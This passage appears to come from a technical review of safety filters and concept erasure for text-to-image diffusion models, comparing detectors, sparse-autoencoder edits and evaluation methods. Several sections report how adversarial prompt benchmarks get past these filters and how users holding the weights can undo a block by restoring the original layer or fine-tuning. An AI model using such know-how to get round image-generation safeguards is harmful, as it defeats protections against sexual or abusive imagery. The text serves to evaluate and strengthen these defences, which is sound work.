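They also tested the detector on 1,600 harmless prompts from OVERT that resemble unsafe ones, after adapting it with 200 others from the same benchmark. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Most of the other detectors did much worse, and several exceeded 15%. A service whose users often ask for medical or artistic images would still need its own test.

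CSTI is designed to detect unsafe requests, so it can flag a request even when the image would have been safe. The subtraction may also hide unsafe content that has already formed. Once nudity appears in the half-formed image, both passes process it, and some of their shared response cancels out. The unprompted pass alone, which Cywiński and Deja used in their recognition test, keeps that information. CSTI also needs guidance, so it doesn't suit distilled models such as SDXL Turbo, which run without the second pass and have few steps to save anyway.

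Liu and colleagues' detector, Wukong, classifies the image at step 10 of 50. It takes the activations just before the U-Net's last cross-attention layer and uses that layer's matrices to compare them, at each image position, with seven words for unsafe content, such as "sexual" and "violence". A small trained network then gives a probability for each category. On I2P, Wukong classified 85.8% of cases correctly, compared with 74.9% for the best of seven text filters.

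Wukong takes about 1.9 seconds to reach a decision on SDXL. Liu and colleagues describe this as more than five times faster than generating a full image and then checking it. Their timings for each stage add up to about 7.9 seconds for a full image, not counting the check, so the speedup seems closer to four times or slightly more.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) describes a third detector, which classifies the noise that the network predicts. It was the closest competitor to CSTI on four of the five generators.

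*FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turns the half-formed image into a rough picture and classifies that. It replaces the slow normal decoder with a linear formula, which can be fitted from as few as 100 examples, then filters out fine detail, which is mostly noise at this stage. Because the classifier takes pictures rather than activations as input, it can be used with several generators, and a new generator needs only its own decoding formula.

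At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard correctly classified 86% to 91% of images from the five generators in its training data, and 74% to 89% of images from four others. It missed about a third of the unsafe images from two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ordinary image classifiers can't replace it at this stage, since one that Yang and colleagues tested labelled every rough picture as unsafe.

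### Checking the prompt or the finished image

Checking the prompt requires no denoising steps. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single vector from the text encoder, the one for the token that marks the end of the prompt, which gathers information from all the words. A three-layer network converts the vector's 768 numbers into a safety score. Qi and colleagues trained the network on 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 attack prompts, some with euphemisms and others with strings of meaningless symbols.

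When a prompt is unsafe, SafeGuider searches for words to remove until the prompt scores as safe while staying close to its original meaning, rather than refusing it. No attack that Qi and colleagues tried succeeded more than 5.48% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't include SafeGuider in their comparison, so the table's figures of about 40% probably understate what a prompt filter can do.

The bigger problem is that a prompt doesn't fully determine the image. Liu and colleagues generated ten images from each I2P prompt, starting from different noise. Only 32% of the images were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. Blocking all of those prompts would prevent every unsafe image, but about 61% of the blocked images would have been harmless. A detector inside the generator can check each image separately.

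A check on the finished image can use the most information, and the same classifier can work with any generator. Some earlier checks, such as Wukong and FlowGuard, learn from labels that a vision-language model gave to finished images, so they in effect predict the result of a later check.

Companies do use such checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes three:

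- A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before it reaches the image generator.
- A second model, which accepts text and images, checks everything that goes into the generator.
- That second model also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

The card doesn't mention any check while the image is forming. On prompts written to produce forbidden images, one of the two versions of the generator produced a safe image 77.0% of the time. OpenAI's filters blocked 21.9% of the requests, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe image, the filters stopped about 95% of unsafe images. By the same calculation, they stopped more than 99% of sexual images but only 78% in a category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The card doesn't report how many harmless requests the filters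 blocked. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a newer version, whose checks may differ.

Other companies use similar filters. According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the company checks users' uploads against databases of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, uses a classifier to find abuse images that aren't yet in those databases, and runs other classifiers to detect attempts to generate such material.

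### Does an SAE beat a plain probe?

A developer can also build a detector without an SAE by training a probe on labelled activations. CSTI is essentially such a probe. No one appears to have published a direct comparison of the two approaches for detecting unsafe content in a diffusion model. Cywiński and Deja tested only SAE features, and Li and colleagues tested only ordinary activations.

With enough labels, the probe will probably do at least as well. The SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information the activation lacks, and they may lose some. The two SAEs in SAeUron leave almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. The signal also seems easy to read without an SAE. Li and colleagues found that a linear classifier did better on average than three more complex ones, including a small neural network.

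An SAE could still help when labels are scarce, because a few relevant features may be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activation values. If a new kind of harmful content appears before anyone has labelled examples, the developer could also find which features are active on the first few images and watch for those.

Results from language models are mixed. The AxBench benchmark found that simple methods, such as taking the difference between two average activations, detected concepts better than SAE features did. But *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers using SAE features beat those using ordinary activations on safety tasks. The choice of baseline and the way each team pooled the features could matter as much as the SAE itself.

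A fairly simple experiment for diffusion models would keep CSTI's layer, steps and 400 training examples, replace the raw activations with SAE features, and compare how many unsafe images each version detects at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison would be worth repeating with only 20 examples, and with only the five best features. For now, a plain probe is the better default for detection alone, because it needs a few hundred labelled examples, while each of SAeUron's SAEs took more than a day to train.

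### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are unsafe, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe prompts | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless prompts | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The detector raises 2,093 alarms, of which 95 (4.5%) are correct. Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so this high share of false alarms doesn't show up in their results. With 100 of each, the same detector would raise 97 alarms, of which 95 would be correct.

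Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct at the 5% false-alarm rate that Li and colleagues used for their comparison. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 harmless prompts. Confirming a rate that low requires a large test, because 300 harmless prompts would produce an average of only 0.3 false alarms.

A large service would have too many false alarms for people to review. OpenAI reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products, or more than half a billion a day. Wrongly flagging 2% of those would mean over 10 million false alarms every day.

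Rare alarms also limit how much computation early stopping can save. In the example, the detector stops about 2% of jobs, so if each stop saves 70% of the work, the service saves only about 1.5% overall. The service could instead let flagged images finish and send them to a slower, more accurate check, which would add little computation. If that second check had the same error rates as the detector and made independent mistakes, about 90 true alarms and 40 false ones would remain, so 69% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second check would also let through about five unsafe images that the detector had caught.

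In practice the two checks' mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a marble nude or a photograph of a rash could mislead both. For images that are illegal to possess, there is also a strong reason to stop generation early, regardless of the compute involved, because the finished picture then never exists.

### What features add for a reviewer

An SAE can show a person reviewing an alarm which concepts are active in the image, in addition to a risk score. For example, where a plain probe gives only a score of 0.93, an SAE might show that a "bare skin" feature and a "marble" feature are active on the same torso, which suggests a statue. This evidence is especially useful if the service stopped the job early, because there is no finished image to look at.

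Features can also help the developer find patterns in the mistakes. If 600 of the 1,998 false alarms involve the marble feature, the developer can collect more pictures of statues and adjust the detector. With only the scores, someone would have to look through the images to notice what they have in common.

A linear probe can also show where unsafe content appears in an image, by scoring each position separately to produce a heatmap. An SAE adds separate features that people can name, but those names can be wrong. For example, the "lights" feature responded to party decorations in general. A reviewer who trusts a misleading name might dismiss a real problem, so the review screen should show the images that activate each feature most strongly alongside its name.

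It is not yet known whether seeing the active features makes reviewers faster or more accurate. A company could test this by giving some reviewers only the risk score and a preview, giving others the active features as well, and comparing the two groups' speed and mistakes on the same alarms.

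## Testing whether a block holds

A filter's published score depends both on what the filter did to the images and on how a classifier labelled them. An evaluator should therefore check the classifier first and then look at the images. Next, the evaluator should count sensitive content under a fixed rule, test the filter with new starting noise and adversarial prompts, and consider who will have the model's weights. Each check can make a filter look better or worse than it is.

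### Checking the classifier

Kumar and colleagues, who developed BLOCK, replaced UnlearnCanvas's style classifier because it correctly identified the style of only 2% to 6% of unmodified images from newer models. Random guessing among the 50 styles would be right 2% of the time. The benchmark's object classifier was still 91% to 95% accurate.

If a classifier recognises a style in 4% of the unmodified model's images, that model gets an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 96% with nothing erased, so an evaluator should always ask for the unmodified model's UA.

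Kumar and colleagues chose LLaVA as the replacement and had it pick one style from a list of ten. To check its answers, two people judged 100 generated images, ten per style. Both saw the intended style in 89 of them, and LLaVA picked that style for 84 of the 89, or 94%. In the main experiment, though, LLaVA was right for only 32% to 63% of unmodified images, depending on the model, so the 100 images were probably easier than average. The check also gives little evidence of how well LLaVA detects the faint traces of a style that a partial erasure leaves.

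LLaVA has to choose from a list of ten styles, with no option for "none of these". If its answers were spread evenly across the list whenever a picture showed none of the ten, a perfect erasure would get a UA of about 90%. On Flux, the unmodified model already scores 68%, and BLOCK's 88.6% is close to 90%. On SD3.5, the unmodified model scores 38%, and BLOCK's 69.6% is a little over halfway from there to 90%. The list also contains both Picasso and Cubism, so a clearly cubist picture that LLaVA labels "Picasso" counts as a successful erasure of Cubism.

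Other teams use stricter rules to decide whether a block worked. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if it appears anywhere in the classifier's top ten predictions, while UnlearnCanvas counts only the top prediction. If the classifier ranks "Van Gogh" second for an image, the block succeeds on UnlearnCanvas but fails under the stricter rule.

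The final score should also come from a different classifier than the one used for tuning. Otherwise, a developer who tries dozens of edit strengths may pick one that evades the classifier without removing the concept. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using NudeNet to guide their erasure of nudity and another detector, Open-NSFW2, to score it. They also had people judge 2,000 images per method.

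### Looking at the pictures

UA ignores image quality. Cassano and colleagues tried to correct for this by averaging UA with the two retention scores and the share of edited images without artifacts. Including the artifact measure lowered SAeUron's average for objects from 82.3% to 72.5%. Patch replacement with G-SAE had the best average on the three standard scores, but patch replacement with SAEmnesia was slightly ahead once artifacts were included (91.4% to 90.9%).

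Detectors for sensitive content have the same weakness. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to sort images into four groups: safe, partial violation, full violation, and not relevant. The last group is for images that have lost their subject, such as a nudity test image with no recognisable person.

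On 79 adversarial nudity prompts, the weight-editing method RECE produced no full violations, but 45.6% of its images were irrelevant, compared with 3.8% for the unmodified model. Kil and colleagues' method produced 2.5% full violations and 1.3% irrelevant images. A test that counted only full violations would rank RECE first despite its high rate of irrelevant images.

A four-way judge also makes mistakes. Qwen3-VL agreed with human judges on 82.6% of images overall, 93% for sexual content, and only 70% for harassment, with about 40 images per category. It is a reasonable judge of nudity, but a difference of a few points between two harassment filters could easily come from its mistakes. The "safety rate" that Kil and colleagues report also counts partial violations as safe, which some services wouldn't accept.

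### Counting nudity under a fixed rule

NudeNet counts depend on the confidence threshold and the list of body parts, and papers from 2026 choose both differently:

- *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) flags an image if any body-part class scores above 0.45, and adds a multimodal model as a second judge.
- *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and counts nine categories, including feet, armpits and bellies.
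- *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) also uses 0.6 but counts only buttocks, female breasts and female genitalia.
- *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts four categories: the anus, female breasts, and the genitalia of either sex.

The choice of which body parts to count can change which method performs best. Cywiński and Deja publish separate counts for each body part on I2P, so we can apply different counting rules to the same images. AdvUn, in the last column, uses adversarial training.

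| Body parts counted | Unmodified | SAeUron | AdvUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 743 | 18 | 23 |
| Buttocks, female breasts, female genitalia | 313 | 7 | 2 |
| Female breasts, genitalia of either sex | 291 | 5 | 2 |

SAeUron has fewer detections than AdvUn on I2P only if feet and armpits count, because they make up 21 of AdvUn's 23 detections. (The published total for AdvUn is 28, but the counts in its row add up to 23.) The remaining counts are too small to show that AdvUn is better, and AdvUn did more damage to everyday images, with an FID of 17.18 against SAeUron's 14.37. But having the fewest detections on I2P means little without a list of the body parts detected.

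NudeNet also detects nudity where there is none. *VisualErase* (2026) shows flagged images with no recognisable explicit anatomy, and argues that counting every detection as a successful attack overstates how much explicit content returns. Its own rule combines NudeNet's score with answers to two questions from LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for judging image safety. The researchers chose the cut-offs on 83 labelled examples and used them unchanged for every model and attack.

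NudeNet's false detections therefore make a filter look worse than it is, and ruined images make it look better. An evaluator can measure both effects by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged images.

### Trying new starting noise

A prompt that passes once may fail the next time, because each image starts from different random noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues generated images from 200 nudity prompts with one fixed seed (the number that determines the starting noise), and then with 20 other seeds. They took the prompts that had passed the first test and counted how often nudity came back:

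| Method | Failures, fixed seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Nudity in later images from prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The first two columns are close, so a test with one seed per prompt gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. But it doesn't reliably show whether a particular prompt is safe, which matters because users can run the same prompt again if they don't get the picture they want. UCE failed on 71 of the 200 prompts at first, and a quarter of the later images from the other 129 also showed nudity.

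These tests didn't include an SAE filter. An SAE edit may have the same problem, because it acts only where the chosen features are active, and their activity depends on the starting noise. Running each I2P prompt with several seeds would show how much the starting noise affects blocking.

### Adversarial prompts

Some users will write prompts to get past a filter. The available results for SAE methods come from papers that propose a defence, so an independent team might find that such prompts succeed more often.

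SAeUron blocked nudity very well in Cywiński and Deja's test on 143 prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, a public attack benchmark. The original prompts never produced nudity, and only two of the adversarial versions (1.4%) did. The adversarial versions raised ESD's rate from 20.4% to 76.1% and SalUn's from 1.4% to 11.3%. With only 143 prompts, SAeUron's true rate under attack could plausibly be as high as 5%.

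Its results for objects were much worse. These are the UA scores that Cassano and colleagues measured with the same attack:

| Method | UA before attack | UA after attack | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 49.5 |
| SAeUron's features with patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% | 56.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 40.1 |
| SAEmnesia's features with patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% | 34.9 |

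Patch replacement therefore makes cleaner pictures but doesn't make the block harder to break. After the attack, the original SAEmnesia edit still blocks slightly more than the version with patch replacement, and the score after the attack is the one that matters to a service. Cassano and colleagues describe patch replacement as an improvement for SAEmnesia because the score drops less under attack, but it drops less only because it was lower to begin with.

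Cywiński and Deja also saw a large drop for objects in their own tests, but argue that it is mostly a measurement error. They say SAeUron removes the object and puts nothing recognisable in its place, so the classifier assigns an arbitrary label. When that label happens to be the erased object, the test counts the attack as successful. As evidence, they compare the images with the object's name using CLIPScore. The average score was 0.233 before the attack and 0.240 after a successful one, so the images hardly became more like the object.

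The argument is plausible because the classifier has to choose one of 20 objects, so a random guess would name the erased one 5% of the time. The test allows 40 tries and needs only one hit. If each try were an independent random guess, 87% of attacks would succeed without the object ever appearing, which is more than enough to explain the fall to 34.2%. Guesses on similar images wouldn't be independent, so the true share is probably lower. NudeNet doesn't have to name a body part if it detects none, which may be one reason SAeUron's nudity result is much better.

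The CLIPScore evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cywiński and Deja don't give the score of images that show the object. If those images averaged 0.30, the attack would have closed 11% of the gap between their score and that of blocked images before the attack. If they averaged 0.25, it would have closed 43%. A few objects could also have come back completely without raising the average much. The attacked images printed in the paper show no sign of the target, but they cover only four objects.

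Even if the reply is right, it doesn't make SAeUron a good filter for objects. A picture that the classifier can't classify reliably may be one of the spoiled images that Cassano and colleagues found so often. An easy way to settle the dispute would be to show people the attacked images and ask whether the object is there, with "no" and "I can't tell what this is" among the possible answers.

For BLOCK, Kumar and colleagues report success rates on three attack benchmarks:

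| Benchmark | SD3.5, unmodified | SD3.5, BLOCK | Flux, unmodified | Flux, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 58.1% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 15.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 61.5% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.9% |
| UnlearnDiff | 63.7% | 34.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

At best, BLOCK fails to stop one in four attempts on SD3.5. On a fourth benchmark, P4D, it fails to stop more than one in three. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, a user who made five would succeed at least once 76% of the time. A company that runs the model itself can at least notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

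On Ring-A-Bell, BLOCK stopped 57% of the attacks that worked on unmodified SD3.5, and 45% of those that worked on unmodified Flux. Flux still has the lower numbers because it was harder to attack in the first place. Ring-A-Bell was designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which may explain why. Kumar and colleagues say that stronger attacks on newer models still need to be developed and that their results aren't "comprehensive robustness guarantees".

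### Suppressed or removed?

All of these tests use finished images, so they can show whether a filter suppresses a concept but not whether the model can still draw it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept missing from a model's outputs can still be recovered from inside the erased model, more often for objects and nudity than for most styles.

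That finding matters most for methods that change the model's weights, because their developers might hope that the concept is gone. SAeUron keeps all the original weights, so the concept is certainly still in the model. Whether suppressing it is enough depends on whether users have access to the weights.

### When the weights are public

Users who have the weights can remove an attached SAE, as Cywiński and Deja acknowledge. Kumar and colleagues call BLOCK's replacement layer "non-removable" and say that it persists even when a user has full access to the model.

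Anyone can undo the edit by putting the original layer back if it is public, as it is for SD3.5 and Flux. The claim by Kumar and colleagues therefore fails for the diffusion models they tested it on, and could hold only for a model whose developer never releases the original version. They are right that deleting the layer breaks the model, and replacing the text encoder doesn't undo the edit either.

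Even then, someone could train the model further. BLOCK changes only the path from the text to the image network, which can still draw the concept. *Erased but Recoverable* describes concept erasure in general as fragile under later fine-tuning, which people routinely do to adapt open models to new styles and subjects. Kumar and colleagues' robustness tests change only the prompt. Their argument that the block persists rests on the model's architecture, and it needs to be tested against changes to the weights before anyone can rely on it.

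In an open release, BLOCK is somewhat harder to undo than an attached SAE, but neither should be the main safeguard. A developer who doesn't want the public to have a model that can draw a certain kind of image has to act before release, starting with the training data.

### A checklist for published claims

- **Baseline:** What does the unmodified model score with the same classifier?
- **Classifier:** Can it answer "none of these"? Have people checked it on erased images as well as ordinary ones?
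- **Image quality:** How many of the images that count as safe still show the rest of what the prompt asked for?
- **Nudity counts:** What are the confidence threshold and the list of body parts? Does the total count images or detections?
- **Seeds:** How many images did the researchers generate from each prompt?
- **Attacks:** What share of attacks still succeeds, and what share succeeds on the unmodified model?
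- **Replication:** Has a team without a competing method reproduced the scores?
- **Access:** Will users have the weights? If so, did anyone test the block after changing them?
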